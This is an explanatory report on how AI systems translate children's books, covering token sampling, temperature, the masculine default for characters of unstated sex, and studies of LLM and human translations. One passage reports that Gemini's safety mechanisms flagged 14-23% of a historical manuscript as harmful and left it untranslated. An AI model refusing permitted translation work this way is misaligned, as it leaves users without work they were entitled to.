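# Bias and Toxicity in AI Translations of Children's Books

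## How AI translates a children's book, and what counts as added bias or toxicity

Machine translation is translation by computer, now often done by a large language model (LLM). Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to follow instructions such as "translate this". ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all work this way. Anyone can give one of them a picture book, a folk tale or a children's novel in one language (the source text) and get back a version in another (the target text).

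An AI translation can read smoothly and still differ from the original in ways that matter to a child. A hedgehog whose sex the author never mentioned may become a "he". The program may also add an insult or soften a cruel passage. Whether such a change counts as bias or toxicity, and whether the translation is responsible for it, depends on what the source text contained and how the program produced the translation.

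### From source text to target text

A translation starts with a text and an instruction. Nuraeni (2025), in *Prompting ChatGPT for Translation*, asked ChatGPT 3.5 for an Indonesian version of *The Tree Rhyme*, a picture book from the online library StoryWeaver. The first instruction was simply "Translate this text into Indonesian", and the answer came back in under three seconds. In that time the program went through the same short cycle hundreds of times:

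1. Software splits the instruction and the source text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into numbers.
2. From everything so far, the model calculates a probability for each token that could come next.
3. The software selects one token and adds it to the target text.
4. The cycle starts again with the new token as part of the input, until the model produces a marker for the end of the answer.

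In the Turkish sentence "Tilki şapkasını kaybetti", a fox loses a hat. Turkish is a genderless language, meaning that it has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun for "he" and "she". The fox is an unmarked character, meaning that the source text does not state or imply its sex. English normally needs a possessive before "hat". In an example with invented numbers, the model assigns "his" a probability of 0.70 after "The fox lost", "its" 0.20 and "her" 0.10. If the software always picks the most likely word, it uses "his" every time, turning a 70% probability into a 100% rate. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, it uses "his" about seven times in ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random choice favours the most likely words.

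The Turkish story continues with "Çok üzüldü", roughly "was very sad", which has no pronoun. An English sentence needs one, and because "his hat" is already part of the input, the model will give "he" a probability close to 1. One uncertain choice on the first page can therefore determine the fox's sex for the whole book. The habit of making a character male when the text doesn't specify a sex is called the masculine default, and human translators have it too.

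The model learns these probabilities in training. In the first stage, pre-training, it processes billions or trillions of tokens (Zemni, Bounaas and Alshehri, 2025, *Clash of AIs*) and picks up patterns of grammar and meaning without anyone labelling them. If foxes with hats are mostly male in that text, "his" will tend to get a higher probability. A low-resource language has little digital text, and especially little translated text, to train on, so the model bases each probability on fewer examples and makes more mistakes.

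Systems built only for translation differ from LLMs mainly in their training data and input. Developers train them on pairs of matching sentences in two languages, and the user supplies a text and picks a language, with no further instruction. They too produce the target text token by token. Often they keep several candidate versions and output the one with the best overall score. Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *SeamlessM4T*, kept ten candidates when their Meta system translated speech into text. Many such systems handle one sentence at a time, so the "his" in the first sentence doesn't affect the second, and the fox's gender may change partway through the story. An LLM that receives the whole story is more likely to be consistent, even when its choice is wrong.

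An LLM user can also describe the translation task. Demirhan Yüksel (2025), in *ChatGPT ve Julia Donaldson*, told ChatGPT 3.5 who had written *Room on the Broom*, who would read it and what the Turkish version was for, then asked it to fix particular lines. Translation-only systems and LLMs are getting harder to tell apart, though. Kong and Macken (2025), in *Can Peter Pan Survive MT?*, wanted to compare seven of each and had to look for older translation engines because some providers had reportedly begun using LLM technology in their translation products.

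After pre-training, developers fine-tune an LLM on examples of good answers. They then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and the developers adjust the model towards the kinds that rate well. One aim is to reduce bias, but this training may introduce other biases. Researchers at the University of Washington (2026) had six leading models write stories about animals, and 57% of the characters were neutral or had no gender, while 2% were female. Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias where the context is ambiguous. That is a hypothesis about products whose training is mostly secret, and the study tested story writing, which, unlike translation, has no source text to follow.

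Safety measures can also prevent passages from being translated at all. In *LLMs for Translation* (2025), a test on a historical manuscript, Gemini's safety mechanisms flagged between 14% and 23% of the text as harmful and left passages untranslated. The manuscript was not a children's book, but folk tales can include violence, such as beheadings, that might also be flagged.

### Bias, toxicity and four things that can happen to them

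Bias here means a systematic tilt in how groups of people, or characters standing for them, are shown or left out. Barrault and colleagues show why the tilt must be systematic with two sentences about a doctor. One mentions the doctor and "her patients", so a translation that makes the doctor a man is wrong. The other gives no clue to the doctor's sex, so only a run of masculine doctors would reveal a bias. Similarly, a translator who has to choose a pronoun for the Turkish fox may write "his", and nobody can call that choice biased without also checking the pronouns given to the badgers and the bears.

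Toxicity is wording likely to insult, demean, threaten or sexualise, including profanity and slurs. It can be identified from a single sentence of the target text, but that doesn't show whether the translation added it, because children's authors often intend their villains to insult people. Added toxicity is toxicity in the target text that has no counterpart in the source text. It can come from a mistranslation, which renders something in the source text wrongly, as when the word for a donkey becomes a vulgar word for a person. It can also come from a hallucination, which is output that corresponds to nothing in the source text.

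Four outcomes are possible for an insult. The sentence pairs below are invented, and the middle column gives the source text in literal English.

| Outcome | Source text | Target text |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | "Stupid goose!" shouted the wolf. | "Stupid goose!" shouted the wolf. |
| Added | The goose forgot the key. | The stupid goose forgot the key. |
| Amplified | "Silly goose!" shouted the wolf. | "Worthless goose!" shouted the wolf. |
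| Removed | "Stupid goose!" shouted the wolf. | "Goose!" shouted the wolf. |

Softening makes an offensive, frightening or sensitive passage milder than in the source text, and removal is the extreme case. Researchers disagree about whether to count it. Barrault and colleagues exclude deleted toxicity from their definition, but the broader definition they quote, by Sharou and Specia, includes toxicity that a translation deletes, changes or leaves in the original language. The broader definition is more useful for children's books because removing a character's bullying changes the story.

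Bias can go the same four ways. A mare who stays a mare is carried over, and an unmarked horse who turns into a "he" has gained a sex. If a mare becomes "the horse", as happened in two of the three AI versions that Zemni and colleagues examined, the translation has removed a fact, though both versions kept "her" nearby and so preserved it by another route. Amplification is different, because a tilt shows only over many characters. Its measure is a subtraction:

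**amplification = rate in the target text − rate in the source text**

Suppose a collection of tales has 20 characters: 10 male, 6 female and 4 unmarked for gender. If an LLM makes all four unmarked characters male, the male share rises from 50% to 70%, an amplification of 20 percentage points. The female share stays at 30%, so counting only the female characters would miss the change.

The result depends on which characters one counts. Excluding the unmarked characters from the source count makes the starting male share 10 in 16 (62.5%) and the amplification only 7.5 points. If the LLM instead splits the four unmarked characters evenly, male characters rise to 60% and female characters to 40%. Each share grows by 10 points, so the gap between them stays the same. A published figure for amplification means little without the denominator and the change in the other group's share.

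The overall toxicity rate can hide how many sentences a translation changed. Suppose five of a novel's 1,000 sentences contain an insult, and the translation drops three of those insults and adds new ones to six other sentences. The rate rises from 0.5% to 0.8%, an amplification of only 0.3 percentage points, although nine sentences changed. Barrault and colleagues compare each sentence with its own translation and count a case only when the output scores higher than the input. Their method would count all six additions but, by design, none of the three removals.

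Bias is also amplified when it is stronger in the translation than in the data the model learned from. In the fox example, if the training text used "his" for 70% of such foxes and the model always writes "his", the extra 30 percentage points come from how the model chooses words. Outsiders can seldom check models for this because, as Walsh told the University of Washington, "we can only poke at them from the outside."

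### Why children's books are unusual input

Nadăș, Dioșan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building Large-Scale English-Romanian Literary Translation Resources with Open Models* that the best-known test sets for machine translation consist mainly of news and other informational text. News is about people, whose names and titles usually reveal their sex. Picture books are full of mice, monsters and talking teapots, and many languages let an author write a whole book about a mouse without specifying its sex.

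Authors also make words up. An invented word has no established translation, so the model has to assemble one from fragments or leave the word untranslated. *Assessment of Human Translation vs. AI Translation in a Literary Work* (Doan, 2025) reports both in Gemini 2.0 Flash's Vietnamese translation of passages from David Walliams's *Awful Auntie*. Translating invented words may add toxicity as well as lose some of the fun. When Barrault and colleagues ran English template sentences through their 2023 speech-to-text translation system, the sentences with nonsense words had the highest concentration of added toxicity of any category. That system is old and was not an LLM, so the finding is a reason to test current models on invented words but is little help in predicting how they will do.

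Rhyme makes translation harder in a different way. Nuraeni asked ChatGPT four times to translate *The Tree Rhyme*, the last time explicitly requesting the original's rhyme pattern, and never got it. A translator who does make the lines rhyme loses some accuracy. For example, a translator might use "fat" to rhyme with "cat", adding an insult that wasn't in the original.

Pictures can supply facts that the words omit. The text may say only that Bear went to market, while the drawing shows a mother bear with a cub on her back. Van Coillie and McMartin (2020), in *Children's Literature in Translation*, list this interplay of image and text among the defining features of translated children's books. A model that receives only the words cannot tell what the drawing shows. Many current models accept images, but the user has to upload the pages.

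A page of a children's book may hold only one short sentence, so a user who pastes in one page per conversation gives the model almost no context. Without the text of page 12, which mentions "Mother Hedgehog", the model may call the hedgehog "he" on page 3. Repetition also multiplies errors. In the Saudi comic that Zemni and colleagues used, a line rejoicing about coffee returns with each new animal. A wrong word in a refrain like that appears on nearly every page, and the total number of errors depends heavily on whether the researcher counts it once or eight times.

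A children's book often has two readers, a child and an adult. Demirhan Yüksel, following the translation scholar Riitta Oittinen, separates books that children read silently to themselves from books that adults read aloud to children who cannot yet read. An adult reading aloud chooses the book and can skip or soften a word on the spot. But an adult who knows only the target language cannot tell whether "stupid" was the author's word, and neither can the child. Van Coillie and McMartin call the relation between adult author or translator and child reader asymmetric. They also note that children's books attract more than the usual cultural and political anxiety when they are translated. Human translators have long adapted stories on purpose for this reason, so a change in an AI translation is not automatically a fault, but it may be a change that nobody decided to make.

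### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence would come from AI translations of children's books, compared with their originals and counted for bias and toxicity. As of December 2026 no large audit of this kind appears to exist. What researchers have published are small studies of quality and style:

| Study | Text and languages | Systems | What the researchers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
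| Zemni and colleagues | 12 extracts from a Saudi comic, Arabic to English | ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude | Errors of meaning, tone and genre |
| Kong and Macken | *Peter Pan*, English to Chinese | 7 LLMs and 7 translation-only systems, February 2025 | 447 features of style, against 7 human translations |
| Doan | Extracts from *Awful Auntie*, English to Vietnamese | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Humour, sound play, idioms, invented words |
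| Demirhan Yüksel | Extracts from *Room on the Broom*, English to Turkish | ChatGPT 3.5 | Accuracy, fluency, style |
| Nuraeni | *The Tree Rhyme*, English to Indonesian | ChatGPT 3.5, July 2024 | Vocabulary, syntax, rhyme |

Two similar studies are Lau, Yong and colleagues (2024), *Comparing translation accuracy in Belt and Road Malaysia children's literature*, which compares ChatGPT 3.5 and 4.0 with human translators, and Tenis (2026), *A Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT 4.0 and Human Translation*, which does much the same for a bilingual book of songs and stories. These studies can show that a certain kind of change happens, but not how often, because each covers only one book and the models are now several generations old. Their error counts can't be read as rates of bias either. Zemni and colleagues, for instance, counted "hurray" as an error because "hooray" is more common, under the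 same scheme that counted the missing mare.

Nadăș and colleagues come closest to the necessary scale. They compared 13 systems on English-to-Romanian translation of short moral fables, using another LLM to score 100 fables per system, and then produced three million translated fables with models they had adapted for the task. The LLM scored accuracy, fluency, coherence, style and cultural adaptation, but not bias or toxicity. A program also wrote the English fables, so they may be biased before translation. However, the collection is public, so someone could count the characters in the fables.

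The second kind of evidence comes from studies that deliberately measured bias and toxicity in AI translations of other texts. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5's translations from English into Italian. *Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (2025) compares how the two systems choose gender in several languages. It reports default patterns that persist across those languages, but cautions that the results hold only for the sentences tested. Controlled sentences let researchers change one word and observe the effect, but they are mostly about adults with jobs, so results for a word like "doctor" may not apply to a character like a dragon.

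The third kind covers children's stories that people translated or that AI wrote from scratch. In *Of mice and monsters and the masculine default*, Wijers and Mihlic followed characters whose sex was unstated from Hungarian and Swedish children's books into English, German and Dutch, and found a significant masculine bias in the translations. Human translations like these provide a baseline for judging a machine's, and similar texts may be in its training data. AI-written stories, such as those in the University of Washington study, show which characters a model produces without a source text. When a model translates, the source constrains it, at least wherever the author has stated a character's sex, so bias in the model's own stories is most informative about how it might treat characters whose sex the author left unstated.

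## How human characters are given a gender the author did not state

Children's books identify many characters by a job or role without stating their sex, such as the teacher, the baker or the neighbour upstairs. When an AI system translates such a book from Finnish, Turkish or Basque into English or Spanish, it usually turns these characters into men or women, more often men. The same happens to talking animals, but human characters come with more clues, and researchers have tested them far more.

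### A Finnish teacher in English

Suppose a Finnish story contains the sentence "Opettaja avasi oven, ja sitten hän hymyili lapsille." Word for word, this means "teacher opened door, and then he-or-she smiled at children." Finnish uses "hän" for both "he" and "she", and "opettaja" can mean a teacher of either sex.

An LLM can write "The teacher opened the door, and then" without specifying the teacher's gender. "He" and "she" both fit as the next token, and nothing in the sentence favours either, but the model still has to give each a probability.

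Clues elsewhere in the book can shift those probabilities. If an earlier page calls the teacher Aino, a Finnish woman's name, "she" becomes much more likely. Names can mislead, though. Kari, for example, is a man's name in Finland and a woman's in Norway. The job also makes "she" more likely if most teachers of young children in the training text are women, but that is a guess from statistics and not information about this particular teacher. The best evidence is a plain statement, such as "rouva Virtanen" (Mrs Virtanen) on page 2.

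English also has ways to avoid choosing a gender. "The teacher opened the door and smiled at the children" needs no pronoun. "They smiled" also leaves the gender unstated, although a young listener may think it refers to more than one person. A user can ask for wording like this, but the tests below suggest that systems seldom produce it unasked.

### An English teacher in Italian

Translating from English can cause the same problem without any pronoun. "The teacher was tired" doesn't reveal the teacher's sex, but Italian has "Il maestro era stanco" for a man and "La maestra era stanca" for a woman, so three of the four words change. Because the model writes from left to right, it has to choose a gender with the first word. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) treat the article as the point where the model fixes the gender. In the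 translations they checked, the article and the noun after it agreed in gender 97% to 100% of the time.

Another Italian word for teacher, "insegnante", is the same for both sexes, and so is its shortened article. In "L'insegnante era stanco" or "stanca" ("The teacher was tired"), only the last letter of the adjective shows the teacher's gender. Adjectives can also give narrators a gender. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) gives the example "I am happy", which ends in "contento" if the speaker is male and "contenta" if female. A child narrator who never mentions being a boy or a girl in the English may therefore become one in Italian just by saying "I am happy".

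A translation can give the same character two genders in one sentence. In one line from the *ConGA* test, a speaker tells someone "you're still dry, you're just being nice". TowerInstruct, an LLM tuned for translation, made "dry" feminine and "nice" masculine, although both describe the same person.

### How a 60% preference produces 100 male teachers

The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose 100 Finnish books each have one teacher whose sex the author left open, and for each teacher the model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%. As with the fox's hat, the outcome depends on how the software chooses between the two words. If it always takes the more likely word, all 100 teachers become men, an amplification of 40 percentage points over the model's 60%. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 60 do.

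Most real settings lie somewhere between these two. The software raises each probability to the power of 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

**share of "he" = 0.6^(1/T) ÷ (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))**

| Temperature | Male teachers in 100 books |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 60 |
| 0.5 | about 69 |
| 0.2 | about 88 |
| 0 (always the likelier word) | 100 |

At temperature 0, even a preference of 51% to 49% would produce 100 men.

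This affects how to read the published tests, because researchers often set the temperature to 0 so that others can repeat their work. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, did so for several models and acknowledge that it hides the variation people see in everyday use. If 86 of 100 characters come out male in such a test, the masculine form was the likelier one for those 86, perhaps only slightly. The result doesn't mean that each character had an 86% chance of being male.

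Random choice doesn't give any one child a balanced book, either. The first pronoun largely determines the later ones, as it did for the fox, so if 100 families each translate the book at temperature 1, about 60 will get a male teacher throughout and about 40 a female one. A publisher who translates the book once prints whichever version the model produced.

The first choice can also be hard to undo. If "rouva Virtanen" first appears on page 20 of a book translated page by page, the model may use the right gender from there on, but the user has to correct the first 19 pages.

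### What systems choose when the text gives no clue

The largest of the tests, Translate-with-Care (Zahraei and Emami, 2025), has 3,950 short scenarios for translation into English from Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. GPT-4 drafted 3,436 of them, which people then checked, and human annotators wrote the other 514. Each scenario introduces two people, typically a man and a woman, and continues with a genderless pronoun. In 1,593 scenarios, nothing shows which person the pronoun refers to, but a stereotype might influence the choice. Another 790 are equally ambiguous but involve no stereotype. The remaining 1,567 contain a clue that shows who is meant.

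In one of the Finnish sentences, which could come from a fairy tale, a duke and a duchess are on tour and "hän" ("he" or "she") likes photography. GPT-4 and Google Translate both translated "hän" as "he". An older translation system, mBART-50, translated it as "she", and Meta's SeamlessM4T v2 left out the photography.

Rescigno and colleagues tested two systems, TowerInstruct and mBART, on translating sentences from an existing dataset from English into Italian. A linguist marked each person in the English as male, female or ambiguous, then marked every Italian word that showed a gender. Many ambiguous people stayed ambiguous because Italian usually drops subject pronouns, but each system gave a gender to 250 people whose gender the English did not state.

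The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from translations out of Chinese. In *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, Xu, Mendes and Hsu (2026) put 45 occupations into the sentence "I recently got acquainted with a(n) …" and had eight systems translate the resulting sentences into European Portuguese in February and March 2026.

| Test | Translation | System | Masculine | Feminine |
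|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zahraei and Emami, scenarios open to stereotypes | Six genderless languages to English | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60% | 22% |
| | | Google Translate | 75% | 19% |
| Rescigno and colleagues, ambiguous people given a gender | English to Italian | TowerInstruct 7B | 86% | 14% |
| | | mBART | 88% | 12% |
| Xu and colleagues, sentences with no clue | Chinese to Portuguese | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 16% |
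| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 11% |

The gender bias runs in the same direction in every row, but the rows are not a ranking. GPT-4 used "they" in 13% of its scenarios, an option that the Italian and Portuguese translations mostly lacked. The Chinese test has only 45 sentences of this kind per system, so the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude amounts to three occupations.

Zahraei and Emami also published accuracy scores. When a person's sex was not stated, they accepted only "one" as correct, as in "One is helpful and kind." GPT-4 almost never used "one" this way, and few editors of children's books would want it to. Its overall accuracy of 36% therefore largely reflects this scoring rule, and the pronoun counts are more useful.

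Companies have since replaced all the models that produced these figures. The most recent commercial output in these studies is a single pair of ChatGPT translations from July 26, 2026, which Manna and colleagues print as an example without naming the model version. The masculine default persisted from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.2 in early 2026, across quite different tests, so it is reasonable to look for it in newer models, but the percentages may have changed.

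### The masculine default and job stereotypes

If a translation makes a teacher male when the author gave no gender, the model may be defaulting to male for everyone, or it may associate teaching with men. The masculine default applies whatever the character's job, while a stereotype depends on the job and can favor either gender, so a nurse may become a woman in a translation where everyone else is a man.

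Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, separate the two with a formula. They gave small Llama models the beginnings of English sentences, such as "The salesperson laughed because", and subtracted the probability of "she" from the probability of "he". They then fitted the difference to three things:

**P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype + b × factual gender + c**

The stereotype score runs from −1 for a job that people strongly associate with women to +1 for one they associate with men. Factual gender covers words like "king" and "queen", and c is the masculine default, the lead "he" has when both scores are zero. For Llama 3 8B, a was 0.262, b was 0.333 and c was 0.082. The formula therefore gives "he" a lead of about 8 points for a job with no stereotype and 34 points for the most male-stereotyped job, and gives "she" a lead of 18 points for the most female-stereotyped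 job. In this test, where an older model continued English sentences, a strong female stereotype could outweigh the masculine default.

Stereotypes rarely determined the gender of occupation words translated from Basque. Murillo and colleagues had 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, translate 1,827 Basque sentences containing genderless occupation words into Spanish. Fourteen of the systems also translated them into French. The researchers compared the gender of each translated occupation with employment statistics for the Basque Country. Every system favoured masculine forms.

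The clearest case was the housekeeper. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque data, yet across the systems, masculine forms appeared in Spanish about 24 times as often as men's 3.5% share of the job would predict. This implies that roughly 85% of housekeepers were translated as male. Tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, all mostly women, showed the same pattern. Only the nurse was mainly feminine in several systems.

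Real employment patterns had some influence on the gender the systems chose. For translation into Spanish, the correlation between a system's choices and employment statistics was 0.49 for GPT-5 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Systems were somewhat more likely to use a feminine form for a job that women usually do, but they favored masculine forms so strongly overall that they still used them for most such jobs.

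Translate-with-Care reports a similar pattern. In scenarios about leadership, GPT-4 wrote "he" 4.3 times for every "she". In scenarios about conventionally feminine traits, the ratio fell to 1.5, so stereotype had a large effect, but "he" was still more common. The Chinese test includes 45 occupations, and women hold more than 60% of the jobs in 15 of them, including teacher, nurse and secretary. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no clue to the person's gender, it produced only five feminine nouns, so it made at least ten of those 15 occupations masculine.

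The reason the default is so strong is less certain. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025), which measured the probabilities 24 models gave to masculine and feminine versions of the same sentence, suggests that masculine forms are favoured because they are more common in training text and often take fewer tokens. German "Lehrerin" (female teacher), for instance, is "Lehrer" with an ending added. The study found stereotypes about character as well as jobs. Across 30 languages, the models most strongly associated women with being beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men with being leaders, strong and tough. A translation could therefore turn a tidy child into a girl and a tough one into a boy when the author stated neither gender, although the study measured probabilities, not translations.

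### When the author did state the gender

Every "he" discussed so far has been a guess, because the source text did not state the character's gender. It is a mistranslation, however, to make the teacher a man when the source text calls her "she".

Rescigno and colleagues count people whose gender the English made clear separately from those whose gender it left ambiguous. Among the people whose gender was clear, TowerInstruct translated 8 women as men and no men as women, while the older mBART translated 25 women as men and 2 men as women. These errors also favor men, but they are far fewer than the masculine translations of ambiguous people, of which TowerInstruct produced 215 and mBART 221.

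In the Chinese test, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the occupation the right gender in at least 95.6% of cases when the sentence contained "he" or "she". All eight systems were right every time when the word "male" or "female" came directly before the job. A model can therefore be very reliable when the author has stated a character's sex and still make nearly all other characters male.

The translation-only systems used the feminine form much more often when the pronoun came before the job. In sentences such as "I recently got acquainted with a dentist, and she is very meticulous", where the pronoun comes after the job, Google Translate used the feminine form in only 29% of cases and DeepL in 24%. When the pronoun came first, in a sentence about someone whose care had earned everyone's trust, the figures were 80% and 98%. Storybooks often use the harder order. For example, a baker may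 open the shop in one line and be called "she" only in the next.

Sometimes a system has to infer a character's gender from a fact in the text rather than a pronoun. In one Indonesian scenario, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity. This must be the uncle, but GPT-4 chose "she", apparently relying on the cooking instead of the zero gravity. Overall, GPT-4 got 89% of such scenarios right and Google Translate got 55%. Google Translate wrote "he" in 85% of them, although the correct answers were split almost evenly between "he" and "she".

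A translation can also follow a stereotype even when the author has made the character male. In the ChatGPT example from July 2026, a cook makes soup for a housekeeper "because he helped clean the room". "He" is the housekeeper, but the Italian translation uses "la governante", which makes the character a woman.

However, some apparent errors are correct translations. *WinoTR* (Albayrak, 2026) tested translation from Turkish into German and Spanish by DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o. Even when the Turkish contained a word for "man" or "woman" that went against the stereotype, 51% of the translated occupations had the stereotypical gender. But in a sentence like "The developer argued with the designer because the woman didn't like the design", the woman could be a third person, so a masculine occupation is not necessarily an error. The automatic method also failed to label about 43% of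 the translations, so the 51% figure is rough.

Manna and colleagues looked inside three translation-tuned LLMs to find out how a stated gender affects the output. They used 1,582 pairs of English sentences that differ only in "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations were correct. The best model, TowerPlus, translated 64% of the pairs correctly in Italian and 87% in Spanish, far above the general model it was built on. But when they replaced the pronoun with a neutral one, TowerPlus chose the masculine 89% to 93% of the time, slightly more often than the general model. An earlier study, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), had found that translation training reduced this masculine default from about 85% to 75% in the older TowerInstruct. Better use of gender clues evidently doesn't always come with a weaker default.

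The researchers then switched off some of the attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The heads they chose responded strongly to the pronoun and made up fewer than 3% of the total. Depending on the model and language, between 19% and 79% of the correct feminine forms became masculine, while no more than 10% of the masculine ones became feminine. Switching off random heads had little effect. These models seem to rely on information from the pronoun to produce feminine forms, but can largely produce masculine forms without it.

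### Is a masculine form bias or just grammar?

A Spanish or Italian translator might object that in much of this the systems are following grammar. Both languages force a choice of gender and traditionally use the masculine when a person's sex is unknown. Murillo and colleagues partly agree, writing that the preference they found reflects the conventions of Spanish and French but that the systems exaggerate it.

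A masculine translation is easiest to defend where the language has no real alternative. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of tests for Icelandic, points out that Icelandic adjectives and pronouns correctly take the masculine after a masculine noun, whatever the person's sex. One such noun is "kennari" (teacher), which Icelanders also use for women. The study also found that one dataset meant to measure gender bias contained feminine job titles that don't exist in Icelandic. A system is right to choose the real masculine word over an invented feminine one.

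The objection is much weaker for English, because English grammar doesn't require "he" for the Finnish teacher. Zahraei and Emami also showed that a system can learn to avoid it. After they trained mBART-50 further on their scenarios, it chose a neutral pronoun in 93% of those open to stereotypes, though its general translation quality fell slightly.

In Italian or French, whether a masculine form gives a character a gender depends on whom it refers to. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) distinguishes masculine generics, which are supposed to cover everyone, from masculine forms for a particular man. "Un athlète doit s'entrainer régulièrement" (an athlete must train regularly) is about athletes in general, while "cet étudiant" (this student) refers to one male student. Most characters in stories are particular people. A rule for people in general may justify a masculine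 plural for a class of pupils, but it is a weak defence of "il maestro" for a teacher who opens a door on page 1, because an Italian reader will picture a man. The language forced the translation to choose a gender, but not to choose the same one for nearly every character.

It's doubtful that readers take the masculine as neutral, even for groups. Doyen and Todirascu summarise several experiments with adults. Gygax and colleagues (2008) showed English, French and German speakers sentences about groups such as social workers, and asked whether a second sentence that mentioned women, for example, was a sensible continuation. English speakers followed stereotypes, expecting beauticians to be women and politicians to be men. French and German speakers, who had read masculine plurals, tended to expect men even in jobs they associated with women. In a French survey by Lévy and colleagues (2017),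 people asked to name a celebrity named a woman more often when the question used inclusive or neutral wording. Stahlberg and colleagues (2001) found much the same in German.

A grammatically correct French translation can therefore change what a reader imagines. English "beauticians" suggests women to most adults, while the French masculine plural may suggest men. However, none of these experiments used stories or pictures, and an illustration of three women in a salon would presumably influence readers more than a word ending. Children may also respond differently from adults.

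LLMs produce masculine generics even when the prompt contains none. Doyen and Todirascu asked six models general questions in French, with no translation involved. About 28% of the answers contained masculine generics when the question had none, and about 79% did when the question used them. The models rarely offered inclusive alternatives without being asked.

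## How talking animals and monsters become male

Writers in English can ordinarily call a hedgehog "it", which leaves its sex open, but they can't easily write about a teacher for long without "he", "she" or "they". When the original doesn't state a character's sex, translators should therefore find it easier to leave it unstated for an animal than for a person, and for many animals they do. But when human translators into English choose a sex for an animal or a monster, they nearly always make it male. LLMs do the same when they write animal stories.

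### When "it" turns into "he"

The Associated Press stylebook, a manual for American journalists, has had a rule that an animal is "it" unless the writer knows its sex or it has a name. Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine, printed the rule with its examples, including "The dog was scared; it barked. Rover was scared; he barked." The rule doesn't require a named dog to be male, but in the examples Rover is "he", while the named cat is Susie.

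Wijers and Mihlic explain such shifts with the Individuation Hierarchy, a linguistic scale with humans at the top, followed by animals, objects, and then substances and abstract ideas. The more a speaker thinks of something as a distinct individual, the higher it ranks, and the more likely the speaker is to use "he" or "she". Vezzosi (2023), in *She, He or It?*, describes the same tendency in English books for children and teenagers, whose authors often depart from the pronoun rules in traditional grammars.

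A bear with a name, a waistcoat and a plan seems almost human, so "it" starts to sound wrong, and the translator has to pick "he" or "she" for a character that had neither pronoun in the original. An LLM probably makes the same shift because characters with names and dialogue are seldom called "it" in its training text. Each of these details should make "it" less likely as the next word, though tests on translated animal stories have yet to confirm this prediction.

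In German, a noun's grammatical gender usually determines the pronoun. A blackbird (die Amsel) is "sie" ("she"), a butterfly (der Schmetterling) is "er" ("he") and a squirrel (das Eichhörnchen) is "es" ("it"), whatever the animal's sex. A translator who writes "er" for an unnamed butterfly is therefore following grammar. But a name can override the noun's gender. Wijers and Mihlic found that a rabbit called Aromo became "er", although the German word for rabbit is neuter.

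Animals can also become female in translation when their gender follows the grammatical gender of a noun. In E. Nesbit's *Five Children and It* (1902), the sand-fairy is "it" in 85% of the pronouns and "he" in the rest. A 2004 French translation calls the creature a "fée" (fairy), a feminine noun, and Bardet (2022), in *The Psammead or It*, found that 63 of its 64 pronouns were feminine. *A Brief Overview on Gender Representation of Monster Animal Characters* (Bodean-Vozian and Suhari, 2026) reports that the mouse in *The Gruffalo* is male in Romanian and female in French. This matches the gender of the ordinary word for "mouse" in each language. Grammar can even override the gender the author chose. Languages of the World's *More on sex, gender and translation* notes that most Russian translators of *Alice* made the male Caterpillar female because "gusenica" is feminine.

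### What human translators did

Wijers and Mihlic collected 26 Hungarian children's books, 18 of them with an English translation and 12 with a German one, and 24 Swedish books with Dutch translations. They used keyword searches, scripts and their own reading to look for animals, monsters and living objects whose sex the original didn't specify. They found few, because many books mention creatures only in the plural or state their sex from the start. They then recorded each character's gender in the translation, almost always from the pronouns.

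| Translation | Characters | Masculine | Neuter or neutral | Mixed or other | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian to English | 56 | 29 (52%) | 20 (36%) | 6 (11%) | 1 (2%) |
| Hungarian to German | 32 | 22 (69%) | 3 (9%) | 0 | 7 (22%) |
| Swedish to Dutch | 79 | 57 (72%) | 7 (9%) | 12 (15%) | 3 (4%) |

One of the masculine characters is Gömbi, from a picture-book series by Erika Bartos. In the Hungarian, Babóca helps Gömbi climb a slide and catches "őt" at the bottom. The pronoun can mean "him" or "her". The English version is "Dolly helped Bubble up the slide and caught him at the bottom." This makes Bubble a boy, and nothing in the English sentence would make a parent suspect that the translator chose the character's gender.

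The neuter characters include an unnamed giant octopus that threatens to swallow a ship and its crew, and it remains "it" throughout. Only one of the 56 characters, a catlike creature called Kattykit, became female. Most of the six mixed characters began as "it" and became "he" for the rest of the story once they started to act more independently. The exception was a dragon, for which the translator alternated between "it" and "he".

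The same shift occurs in other languages. In the Dutch version of Astrid Lindgren's *Ronia, the Robber's Daughter*, a horse is called "het" ("it") at first and "hij" ("he") once it has a bigger part in the story. Dutch grammar would have allowed "het" throughout. Names also gave translators into German more freedom. One translator called a piglet Rosinchen ("little raisin"), which is neuter like the squirrel, but named its elf friend Wicht Wichtelmann, roughly "Elf Elfman". In the Hungarian, neither name indicates a sex.

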